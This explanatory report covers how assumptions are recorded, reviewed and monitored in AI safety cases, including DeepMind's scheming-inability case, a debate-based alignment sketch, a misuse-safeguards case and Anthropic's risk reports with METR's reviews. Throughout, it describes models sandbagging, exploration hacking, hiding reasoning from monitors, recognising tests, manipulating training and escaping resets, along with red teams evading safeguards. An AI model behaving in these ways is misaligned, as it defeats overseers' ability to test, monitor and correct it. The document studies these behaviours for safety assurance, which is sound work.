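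*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by a larger team. Six people spent a day a week for three months on a safety case published by Google DeepMind, which argues that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted doubts. Two of them then took one branch of the argument each, looked for defeaters of every element, and criticised each other's work. The team also worked out for itself how severe harm could come about, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case is inadequate.

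One premise the reviewers challenged was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had inferred from it that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers replied with two accidents, neither of which involved stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in August 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, a billion dollars, but the CrowdStrike failure cost more than that in Britain alone, which is enough to refute the premise.

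How much Assurance 2.0 contributed is less clear. The six reviewers had already raised many of the concerns that the structured work developed when they pooled their notes from the first reading, and the more experienced members had spotted more of them. They left a few early doubts undeveloped, including the objection that the case treats scheming ability as all or nothing. Six independent readers might have found most of this with any method. No second team reviewed the document without Assurance 2.0, and one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped create the method.

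Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment that removes known load-bearing assumptions from a safety case, gives the case to groups of reviewers using different methods, and counts how many assumptions each group restores. The evidence on human reviewers is therefore thin. It suggests that one reader is not enough, but it does not show what share of missing assumptions a competent team would catch.

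### Language models as reviewers

A language model can produce a long list of possible defeaters in minutes. In an early test, *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time from two safety cases and compared its suggestions with 123 defeaters written by human analysts. Most of these defeaters concerned the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beam, and the rest concerned a drone's battery. The model's suggestions fully matched more than half of the human defeaters and partly matched more than a third.

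The misses matter more for a register. Gohar and Lutz examined the 17 defeaters that the model had failed to find and saw that it struggled with those that questioned an implicit assumption. One claim about the accelerator depended on detecting the loss of a 10-megahertz signal. The human analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might mislead the system, but the model did not raise this question. However, it did list bird attacks on the drone, which do happen and which the analysts had overlooked.

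*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), a NASA survey, gives reasons to distrust even the successes. The accelerator's safety case was public before the model's training ended, so the model may have been repeating its training data. The published examples are also far smaller than a real certification effort. Of the 14 works the survey found, eight tested whether the models were effective, and Graydon and Lehman judge that none showed they were. They add that it may be fairer to compare the models with people who have a checklist of common defeaters than with people without one.

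Later tests ran into the difficulty of deciding what counts as a good defeater. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed the scores that two safety experts had given to 171 AI-generated defeaters. The experts had scored each one separately for what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance:

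κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of items on which the raters agreed, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the "why" part of the defeaters about a car's cruise control, the experts agreed on 42 of 75, so pₒ was 0.56. Both experts had given mostly top marks, which made pₑ about 0.57 and kappa about −0.02. The highest kappa among the six comparisons was only 0.44.

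Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to predict the scores. It did well, averaging 0.84 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. But it was trained on the defeaters on which the experts had agreed, so this is weak evidence that it could correctly score the ones on which they disagreed.

Models disagree with each other too. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had four models write 960 reviews of four cases. Agreement on the scores, measured with a version of kappa for several raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. The models could point out visible gaps, such as an infusion pump claim, "Overinfusion is mitigated", with nothing beneath it, but all of them sometimes invented problems or referred to elements that weren't there. Without a list of the cases' true flaws, Yu and colleagues could not calculate what share the models had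 found. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), language models gave very similar answers each time they estimated how likely various defeaters of a cyber misuse case were. This shows that the estimates are repeatable, but not that they are accurate.

Gohar and Lutz, and Yu and colleagues, tested models far weaker than those now available, so their results don't show that current models overlook unstated assumptions. A more lasting problem is that researchers have no complete list of unstated premises to check results against, so they can't tell how many even a better model missed. A developer still loses little by asking several models for candidate assumptions, provided that people have time to consider them properly. A reviewer can dismiss a silly suggestion in a minute, but reading four hundred may leave less time and attention for the argument itself.

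### Watching for an assumption to fail

After A5 is found, it still has to be checked regularly, because users' habits may change after the reviewers have approved the case. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has adapted RAND's assumption-based planning to this problem. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption has failed or become dangerously weak. Planners use signposts to detect changes they foresaw, but managers must also regularly ask whether each assumption still holds in order to catch the changes nobody foresaw.

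At Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, the safe storage of methyl isocyanate depended on a refrigeration unit. Somebody switched the unit off, probably to save money, and the plant raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, so the alarm could no longer give early warning. Two years before the gas escaped in 1984, an audit had listed most of the practices that led directly to the accident, but the company never made sure that anyone corrected them.

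An indicator is therefore of little use if the people it might embarrass can adjust its threshold, or if nobody has to act on it. Collecting more data does not solve either problem. NASA's Space Shuttle programme was collecting 600 measurements a month just before it lost Columbia, and Leveson writes that none of them helped to predict the loss. Leveson wants every indicator and its associated action to be traceable to a particular assumption.

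Leveson would object to the "chance of being false" field in the register. Boeing had assumed that a type of battery failure on its 787 aircraft would occur once in ten million flight hours, but it occurred twice in the first 52,000. Leveson would instead consider monitoring any assumption that could fail during the system's lifetime. She makes an exception for meteorites hitting aircraft, which are possible but too implausible to plan for, so her test still requires some judgement of likelihood. A developer could still rank entries by rough probability, as long as a low figure doesn't exempt a load-bearing assumption from monitoring.

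UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires safety performance indicators. As *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains, each indicator compares a measurement from the product's lifecycle with a threshold on which a claim in the safety case depends. Suppose the claim is that a car fails to detect fewer than one in 10,000 of the pedestrians it meets. If the fleet's records show three in 10,000, the claim is false, even if no car has hit anyone. A measure of how smoothly the car takes corners would qualify only if a safety claim depended on it.

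Model M's A5 can have this kind of indicator. Suppose the developer retests the model and counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. The score is 20% with ten attempts, 24% with 200 and 31% with 500. The inability argument fails at 30%, which the score exceeds with 500 attempts, so the developer rewrites A5 with a limit of 200 attempts. This uses four of the ten points of margin and leaves six for errors in A2 and A3.

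| Part of the indicator | Entry for A5 |
|---|---|
| Assumption | No user will make more than 200 attempts at the same hacking task |
| Observable sign | The number of attempts by one customer, including any linked accounts, in the developer's server logs |
| Threshold | 100 attempts for a warning, and more than 200 for failure |
| Owner | Head of deployment, who can suspend customers and withdraw the model |
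| Action at the warning | Suspend the customer the same day and read the logs |
| Action at failure | Mark A5 false and the top claim unsupported. Withdraw the model until reviewers approve a revised safety case |
| Test of the indicator | Each month, a tester makes 120 attempts through several accounts to see whether the warning appears |

Only the reviewers should be able to raise the thresholds, for the reason Bhopal illustrates. The developer could also program its servers to refuse the 201st attempt, but it would still need the count because an attacker can open more accounts. If somebody steals a copy of the model and runs it elsewhere, the logs won't record that use.

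### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case connects such indicators to the argument, so software flags the affected claims as soon as a measurement crosses its threshold. The idea came to AI from work on autonomous vehicles. In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues called for research on when and how developers should update safety cases after deployment. Two months later, Cârlan and colleagues proposed a system for AI safety cases. It combined UL 4600's indicators with arguments that a computer can check, and they demonstrated it on a template for cyber risk.

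Later work has focused more on what to record than on automation. Barrett and colleagues observe that DeepMind's safety case was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but included no measurable condition that would end its validity sooner. During those months, the company would be trying to improve some of the abilities the case relied on the model lacking, because they also make a product more useful. Barrett and colleagues recommend that an AI safety case state which model versions, uses and capability levels it covers, what will trigger a reassessment, and how operating data will feed into that reassessment.

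*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater. Its 16 criteria, drawn from 46 papers and the team's own experience, include how somebody found the defeater, which version of the system it applies to, and what should prompt another look. How somebody found the defeater is easy to neglect. If a reviewer came across A5 by chance, the planned search had missed it and may have missed others. Gohar and colleagues have applied the cards to two systems but have not yet studied whether the cards help users.

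They also point out that somebody has to choose the triggers for automatic monitoring in advance. Software could withdraw support from Model M's top claim within seconds of the 201st attempt, but only because a reviewer had already thought of A5. Reviewers therefore have to repeat the search for defeaters during the system's life, for example when there is a new version of the model or a new group of users.

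### Assumptions that give no sign of failing

Some assumptions can fail without anyone noticing. If A4 is false and Model M underperformed on purpose, the testers see a low score, just as they would if A4 were true. If a hostile state has built better tools than the testers had, it will keep them secret.

A monitor's silence is reassuring only if the monitor would probably have raised an alarm had the assumption been false. Let d be the chance that a sign would have appeared by now if assumption A were false, and suppose there are no false alarms. After a period without any sign, the reviewer's confidence in A should be

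P(A | no sign) = P(A) / (P(A) + (1 − P(A)) × (1 − d))

Suppose the reviewer was 90% confident at the start. If hobbyists who improve Model M's tools usually publish their results, d might be 0.8, and three quiet months would raise confidence to about 98%. For a secretive state, d might be 0.1, and the same three months would raise confidence only to about 91%. If d is zero, confidence stays at 90% however long the silence lasts. A register could include a field for d, or at least for a plain answer to "Would we know?"

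If an assumption could fail without any visible sign, the developer can try to create one. The sandbagging check does this by training the model on worked solutions, although a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. The developer can also hedge against the assumption being false, for example with a filter that would block Model M's help with attacks even if the model were much more capable.

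If neither is practical, the official who signs the safety case should know that it depends on an assumption nobody can check. A review date is a poor substitute because it only obliges somebody to look at the entry again. If there was nothing to observe in the first three months, there will probably be nothing in the next three, and renewing the entry adds no evidence.

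## Assumption lists in research sketches of AI safety cases

Since 2024, researchers have published sketches of AI safety cases, in which they set out an argument that a developer could one day make and guess at the details. As AISI warned, many of these arguments have to assume the results of future experiments or that new methods will be available. Readers need to know what those assumptions are, and four of the best-developed sketches present them in very different ways.

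### Four arguments

The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, which Model M's case follows, begins with the claim that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer identifies the attacks the system could most easily help with, chooses test tasks to stand in for them, and shows that the system fails the tasks. This argument no longer works for the strongest models.

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues also argue from inability in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, the 2025 Google DeepMind safety case that six outside reviewers later examined. Their top claim is that a model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, meaning that it had goals its developers did not intend. They argue that to cause such harm, a model would need both top human-level stealth (skill at getting round oversight) and basic situational awareness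 (an understanding of what it is and how people are using it).

In one of the five stealth tests, the model writes to-do lists from a user's email while secretly trying to make the user miss a meeting, and it has to hide the evidence. In one of the eleven awareness tests, the model needs a database tool that its configuration file has disabled, and it has to discover this and switch the tool back on. The argument holds as long as a model passes fewer than four stealth tests or fewer than nine awareness tests. The most capable models tested passed two stealth tests and three awareness tests.

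Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider a system that could cause serious harm and argue that it would not. The system is an agent that does research inside an AI company, where it might sabotage the work by faking results. Its developer trains it through debates, in which two AI debaters argue over the answer to a question and a human or simulated judge decides which of them to reward. The safety case makes four main claims:

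1. Training has taught the system to debate nearly as well as possible.
2. A system that debates this well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps that fraction small.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, also start from a dangerous model, but the danger comes from its users. Their top claim is that, with safeguards, the expected harm added by the model stays below a threshold. A red team, paid for getting past the safeguards, records how long it takes to get harmful requests answered. The developer then estimates how much this extra work would reduce an attacker's chance of success. The developer keeps testing after release and, if the estimated risk is heading for the threshold, has a month to repair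 the safeguards or restrict access.

| | Cyber inability | Scheming inability | Debate | Misuse safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned | The research system will not cause unacceptable outcomes | The assistant does not raise risk above a threshold |
| Main steps | From the easiest attacks to stand-in tasks to failed tests | Severe harm needs stealth and awareness, and the model lacks at least one | The system debates well, is therefore mostly correct, stays so, and works where a few errors do little harm | From time spent evading safeguards to an attacker's chance of success, with correction within a month |
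| Stated assumptions | A claim at most steps that nothing relevant is missing | Oversight is at least as strong as for human employees, and AI systems resemble them in relevant ways | Low stakes, exploration guarantees, no obfuscated arguments, good human input | Six for the risk model and three for a simulation |
| Where they appear | Beside the steps that need them | In running text, with further caveats near the end | In the introduction, mostly as bullet points | In two numbered lists, which the argument cites |
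| Ranked or tested? | Neither | Not ranked, but the team varied the pass marks | Not ranked, though the text singles out the largest gaps | Neither. Experts judge whether they are cautious enough |
| A premise outside the list | A system that cannot help with the easiest attacks is no great concern for harder ones | The model did not underperform on purpose | The main way training can fail is that the model avoids some strategies | Nobody outside the company will remove the safeguards |

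### What the lists leave out

Goemans and colleagues place assumptions beside the steps that need them, so a reader can see what each one supports but has to collect them one by one. They give no evidence for three of the assumptions. The first is that every cyberattack is either conventional or novel, which is true by definition. The second is that a reviewer who has checked the choice of tasks and the pass marks has checked everything relevant about the tasks. The third is that poor testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test might underestimate a model.

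All three assumptions have the same label, but only the one about conventional and novel attacks is safe to leave unsupported. The one about tasks and pass marks is doubtful even by the template's own reasoning, since Goemans and colleagues warn elsewhere that adding up scores may miss how skills combine in a real attack.

Goemans and colleagues put their premise about the easiest attacks in the explanatory text. The premise could fail if a model were no use to beginners but let experts attack many more targets. They recognise that AI might make attacks larger or more frequent, but leave this to later research.

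The debate sketch's list is the easiest to find because most of it is in bullet points on the second page. One entry is for exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the model isn't exploration hacking. A model does this when it resists training by never trying certain strategies, so that training never rewards them. Another entry is that debaters cannot win with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with realistic computing power. The judges' decisions must also be accurate enough on the questions they see.

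The first main claim also depends on the premise that exploration hacking is the most important way training could go wrong. Buhl and colleagues call this "mostly a hunch" and leave its evidence box blank. Training might also get stuck on a mediocre way of debating, and they have no good evidence against that. A sufficiently advanced model might manipulate the training process, which they rule out by assuming that the system is not extremely superhuman. If the hunch is wrong, even a perfect exploration guarantee would not establish the claim, so the hunch is load-bearing, but it appears only in the full argument and not in the bullet points.

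One of the listed assumptions is that the debate method is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities the debaters assign do not change the final answer. If this assumption fails, the method returns no answer, which makes the system less useful but no more dangerous.

The fourth claim depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, gets one in a thousand wrong, and would need ten wrong actions to sabotage a paper. An average run contains one error, which is too few. But the same average allows for nine clean runs and one with ten errors. If the agent can coordinate across runs, ten runs with one error each would also be enough. Buhl and colleagues plan to reset the data centre after every run. They note that the agent might interfere with the reset, but their bullet points don't mention this, and only the general assumption of low stakes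 covers it.

### Assumptions that somebody knows to be false

Clymer and colleagues say openly that some of their six assumptions about risk are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative. For example, they assume that the number of attempted attacks each year is fixed. If every attacker persists for the same length of time, their formula reduces to

Risk = attempts × damage per success × chance of success

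Suppose there are 50 attempts a year and each success would cause $1 billion of damage. Without the assistant, an attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so the yearly risk is $5 million. With the safeguarded assistant, the chance is 2 in 10,000 and the yearly risk is $10 million, so the assistant adds $5 million.

Suppose the assistant's release attracts another 50 attackers, bringing the total to 100. The risk with the assistant becomes $20 million and the added risk $15 million, although the safeguards work as well as before. The formula uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant, so a developer who corrected that number to 100 would calculate an added risk of only $10 million. To get $15 million, the developer would have to enter 150. The assumption can be made conservative, but entering the true number of attempts is not enough.

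The other list supports a simulation of what would happen if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. In the published run, risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a month to respond seemed short enough. This assumes that the failure would not change how many people attempt attacks or when. News of a trick that defeats every safeguard could well encourage people to try.

Clymer and colleagues give "Expert assessment" as the only support for all nine assumptions and do not say which matter most. They also cite the wrong section number for the simulation's assumptions. The reference leads instead to the six assumptions of the risk model, which are also numbered from one.

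Other premises in the same safety case are labelled "evidence", so a register compiled from the two numbered lists would omit them. One is that nobody outside the company seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. Another is that language models do not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. Both are judgements that could become false during the deployment, and the first would fail if somebody stole a copy of the model.

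### Assumptions in running text

Phuong and colleagues say that their argument holds under certain assumptions, but they explain these in paragraphs rather than in a numbered list. The main assumption is that companies will oversee AI at least as closely as they oversee human employees. In the limitations section, they add that differences between people and AI could make them misestimate how much stealth is necessary. They also say there that they took no measures against sandbagging, but their diagram of the safety case omits the premise that the models did not sandbag.

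One of the four sketches tests one of its assumptions, the pass mark for its awareness tests. A model passes a test if it succeeds in more than 20% of attempts, and the sketch describes such pass marks as somewhat arbitrary. Lowering this one to 10% would raise the best result from three tests passed to four, still far short of nine. The other three sketches contain no comparable check.

When the researchers told models about the relevant configuration settings, success rates rose sharply. They took this as confirmation that the models lacked awareness and not the skill to act on it. But a model deployed inside a company may have access to documents that describe its own configuration. The low scores are therefore reassuring only if the model does not get that information, an assumption the researchers do not discuss.

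The most disputed premise, that severe harm always requires stealth and awareness, reappears in a later safety case for "RobotCorp". *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) calls it surprising that this part of the case does not prove the premise for every route to harm, because safety engineers normally list the hazards first and then argue about each one. The complete RobotCorp case divides the argument by route to harm and adds controls, so the scheming argument no longer has to cover every route by itself.

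### Four kinds of assumption

The assumptions in these sketches are about the world, the model, the tests or research that nobody has done yet.

| Subject of the assumption | Example | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The world | The number of attempted attacks each year is fixed | Data about attackers, or a deliberately high estimate |
| The model | The system cannot manipulate its own training | Tests of the ability, or study of the model's internal workings |
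| The tests | The hacking challenges resemble real attacks | Comparison with how people of known skill perform on the challenges and on real targets |
| Research not yet done | Somebody will find a way to provide exploration guarantees | The research itself |

Dividing the assumptions by kind helps because each kind needs a different reviewer. A police analyst could assess whether the number of attacks is fixed, but could say little about whether a model can manipulate its training. The inability arguments depend most on their tests. The misuse case needs many assumptions about attackers, and the debate sketch depends most on future research.

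Some assumptions belong to two kinds. Clymer and colleagues assume that a model will behave in deployment as it did in testing, which is an assumption about both the model and the tests. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a reason to doubt it. Training two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about rules against scheming made them scheme about 30 times less often. But the training also increased their situational awareness, and a later Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.5, showed awareness of being tested in 54% to 80% of cases. The OpenAI models might therefore have schemed less partly because they suspected they were being tested.

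A register needs to treat assumptions about future research differently from other assumptions. Suppose specialists think there is a 60% chance that somebody will develop exploration guarantees within three years. That may be a good reason to fund the work, but it would be a mistake to enter the assumption as 40% likely to be false and approve a system today, because the developer doesn't have a guarantee yet. The model might still be exploring properly, but the developer would need some other reason to believe so.

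A register could give such entries the status "not available" and leave the probability blank. It should also distinguish the method from the fact that the method would establish. For example, the safety case depends on the claim "This model did not hide its best strategies during training", which may be true before anyone invents a technique for detecting exploration hacking.

### Objections from safety engineering

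AI researchers justify safety cases partly by their use in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries, and all research sketches of AI safety cases rely on this justification. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues argue that it holds only if AI researchers also adopt the methods that made safety cases useful in those industries, and they think researchers have adopted too few of them.

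They want the argument to be based on a risk assessment that starts before training and continues until the developer retires the system. The assessment should identify hazards, reduce the risk from each, and record what remains. They object that much of the AI literature considers only catastrophic harm, which leaves the status of lesser harms unclear. They ask, for example, whether giving a model the wrong goal becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage. They also fear that splitting a safety case into separate cases for stages such as pretraining would hide how decisions at one stage affect another.

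Where a drafter starts affects which assumptions they notice. A drafter who starts with a finished model and a set of test results will probably list assumptions about the tests. Starting with hazards requires asking where each could come from, which makes the drafter more likely to notice an assumption about the training data or about who will use the system.

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The case covers two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the argument relies on controls during development, during deployment and afterwards.

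The written explanation by Feakins and colleagues covers goals, strategies, evidence and defined terms but doesn't list assumptions. The argument about two hazardous events would support the top goal only if there were no other such events, and they say they chose two of many. They also take their evidence from published research on a variety of systems, so a developer who used the argument would be assuming that those results apply to its own model.

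They cover the remaining risks in more detail. In the weapons example, the developer cannot remove all the relevant knowledge from the huge training dataset. It trains the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, finds that this is imperfect, and adds training in reasoning about safety rules. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including the possibility that human feedback has made the model more inclined to flatter its users. None of the four sketches names someone to decide whether to accept each of its open assumptions.

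However, an owner can only accept a risk that somebody has described. Feakins and colleagues cite the training against scheming as an example of reducing a risk, from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that the developer might accept the rest. Whether the remaining risk is under 1% depends on the models behaving the same way when they do not suspect a test. If no entry records that assumption, the owner may unknowingly accept a risk above 1%.

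The sketches already address part of the criticism. Clymer and colleagues require testing throughout deployment and describe a safety case as an ongoing process. The debate sketch relies mainly on how the developer trains the system, rather than on tests of a finished product that found nothing wrong. Goemans and colleagues address deployment decisions but say that assurance before deployment matters too. OpenAI's proposal in September 2026 to make training runs conditional on safety documentation is also a step toward what Feakins and colleagues want. The objection about hazards is harder to answer. Buhl and colleagues name three routes to harm (sabotaged research, malicious code and the agent's escape) but develop the argument for only the first.

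### Putting a number on confidence

A decision maker who receives a list of open assumptions will want to know how much doubt they add up to. In 2025, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tried to calculate this for a fragment of the cyber template with just seven components. The team used two methods from Assurance 2.0. One multiplies the confidence in each component, as if they were independent:

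p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993

To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, a reviewer has to be about 99.3% confident in each of its seven components. The other method, which adds up the doubts, gives about the same figure, since a total doubt of 5% shared equally allows about 0.7% per component. The sum of the doubts is a cautious limit because the chance that at least one component is false cannot exceed it, whether or not the components are independent.

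A full safety case would be much larger. With 50 independent components and 99.3% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70%. Getting back to 95% would require about 99.9% confidence in each component. Even 95% would be low for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

The team doubted that anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in a judgement about future events. A premise like the hunch in the debate sketch warrants far less confidence than that. However, the calculation assumes that every component is necessary, and the result could improve if several different arguments supported the same claim. The team considers it an open question whether confidence in an AI safety case can ever be high enough for the most serious harms.

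A developer can also raise confidence by making a weaker claim. Confidence in "the system poses no cyber risk" will be low because one counterexample would refute it. "The chance of cyber damage above $1 billion is no more than 1%" is easier to support. The 1% limit is separate from a reviewer's confidence in the claim. A reviewer who is 90% confident in the claim still thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument has failed to establish the limit.

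The exercise was more useful for deciding what to work on. The team proposes that developers rank the doubts about a safety case by how much each could reduce confidence in the top claim, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to prove justified, and how much effort it would take to resolve. Goemans and colleagues had listed this kind of ranking as future work. With even rough scores, a reader of the debate sketch would know whether to worry first about exploration hacking or about the judges.

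### A research agenda or a basis for deployment

The debate sketch shows that an open list can be useful to researchers. Buhl and colleagues used the list to identify five areas for further work, including better debate methods, ways to prevent exploration hacking, and experiments with human judges. By 2025, experiments had found that debate improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but had not found the same benefit when the debaters had little or no such advantage. This matters because the sketch's second main claim depends on the judges' accuracy. The sketch became the basis of the alignment section of AISI's research agenda.

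Buhl and colleagues do not offer the sketch as a reason to deploy anything, and they say the argument is not strong with current techniques. They gave a similar warning about their 2024 inability sketch, which they did not claim would be sufficient or sound, even for near-future systems. These disclaimers are clear in the papers, but someone who sees only the diagram could mistake it for a finished safety case.

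Google DeepMind's scheming case shows how this confusion can arise. DeepMind cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model's public description, but calls its approach to misalignment exploratory in its own safety framework. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the reviewers thought of 14 possible purposes for the safety case and could not tell whether it had supported the decision to deploy the model.

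How complete the document has to be depends on how it will be used. The reviewers could not determine whether "AI model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. An official who has to approve the deployment needs this information, though a researcher who wants to reuse the tests can manage without it. The reviewers judged that the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth to cause harm in deployment.

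A deployment decision can acceptably rest on some open assumptions, since every safety case in every industry has them. Whoever approves the system has to know which assumptions remain open, how much they reduce confidence in the case, and who will respond if one fails. With enough work, the assumptions in these sketches about the world, the model and the tests could all meet that standard. Buhl and colleagues also hope that several flawed but independent arguments could together make a decent case.

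A safety case for a deployment cannot assume that somebody will invent a method the deployment needs to be safe. If the method does not exist, the developer has to wait for it, find another argument, or choose a deployment that does not need it. For example, a developer could run the debate-trained agent in a sealed data centre to learn whether the assumptions about debate are true. The safety case would have to show that the data centre is secure even if those assumptions are false, and nobody could rely on the research the agent produced there.

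## Assumptions in AI developers' risk reports and in the rules they follow

AI developers also publish risk assessments of models that people already use. Few of these have the full structure of a safety case, but each contains an argument for a conclusion about risk that depends on assumptions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published a series of these assessments since 2025, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several.

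### Anthropic's pilot report

In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 carried a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions the model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. No decision depended on the report. Anthropic had judged Opus 4 too weak to need such a report under its safety policy and wrote it as practice for stronger models.

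The argument has three main claims: Opus 4 is unreliable at long, complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide evidence of its actions during them, and it is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic then considers nine routes to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models, and judges how reassured it is about each.

The closest thing to a register is a sentence in the introduction that names four supports for the conclusion: the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and Anthropic's monitoring and security. Anthropic adds that substantially weakening any one of them could substantially increase the risk, so it evidently regards all four as load-bearing. More specific premises appear beside the claims they support.

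One of these is that, for many complex kinds of sabotage, Opus 4 "will need to reason overtly in detectable ways". The model can write out its reasoning before it acts, and a monitor can read what it writes. Much of the argument depends on this:

1. Anthropic ran three tests of skill at sabotage, and all three monitor the model's reasoning in some form. In one, the model had to complete a harmful side task without getting caught, but when it wrote out its reasoning it could not stop mentioning the side task.
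2. Such results help to show that Opus 4 cannot cover its tracks. But if it could decide silently that it was in a test, it might have mentioned the side task on purpose, to look harmless.
3. The claim that Opus 4 cannot cover its tracks is a reason to trust Anthropic's audit of the model's goals and its monitoring of the model at work.
4. The audit and the monitoring help to justify low ratings for most of the nine routes.

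If the premise were false, the conclusion would still have support, because Opus 4 would still be unreliable at complex tasks, but confidence in it would fall. Anthropic gave a reason to doubt the premise when it disclosed that its training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but disputes this premise. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory do a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not reveal. METR considered this unlikely, and its confidence in the conclusion fell only slightly.

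METR also drew up its own "assurance checklist" of assumptions that it expected to be load-bearing. It sent the checklist to Anthropic near the start of the review and asked the company to confirm each assumption. It then followed up on some points, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and how far training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. A reviewer's checklist can catch a premise that the drafter never thought to mention. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers, so outsiders can't see how well the assumptions held up.

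In its review, METR also asked Anthropic to spell out which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out differently. For example, Anthropic gives three reasons for believing that Opus 4 cannot cover its tracks, and METR could not tell which of them mattered most.

Anthropic set conditions under which the report would cover a later model. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. In a footnote, Anthropic notes that those two models tend to recognise tests, and describes this as a warning sign that future models might be able to subvert the assessments.

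### The regular reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under a new version of the company's safety policy. It covers all of Anthropic's models, including those it uses only internally, and the company expects to publish a new report every three to six months. One of the four numbered claims in the section on sabotage is that Claude Opus 4.6 cannot undermine the assessment of its own alignment. The pilot addressed this possibility in a passage after each claim, under headings such as "Could this picture be significantly distorted by deception?" The February report covers it in a separate claim with its own evidence, including exercises with deliberately misaligned models and a discussion of how realistic the tests were.

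METR separately reviewed the sabotage argument for Opus 4.6 and published reviews of the original and a revised version (METR, 2026). It recommends reading the review of the original, which shows what Anthropic had written before METR commented. One concern in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment.

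METR was harsher about a different part of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report does not adequately support this claim. METR was judging the argument, so the risk itself could still be very low.

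In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating. It also disclosed that a classifier, a program that screens a model's conversations for dangerous content, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, the gap led to a retroactive downgrade in the category for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The February report had listed real-time classifiers among the protections against such weapons. Any argument that relies on a safeguard assumes the safeguard works, and a developer can check this directly, for example by regularly sending requests the classifier should block.

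In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. The company's format, however, makes assumptions harder to track across documents. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Anthropic in November presented the alignment risk of its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as a set of changes from the previous assessment. This avoids repetition, but an assumption that the update does not mention remains in force, and readers have to find it in an older document.

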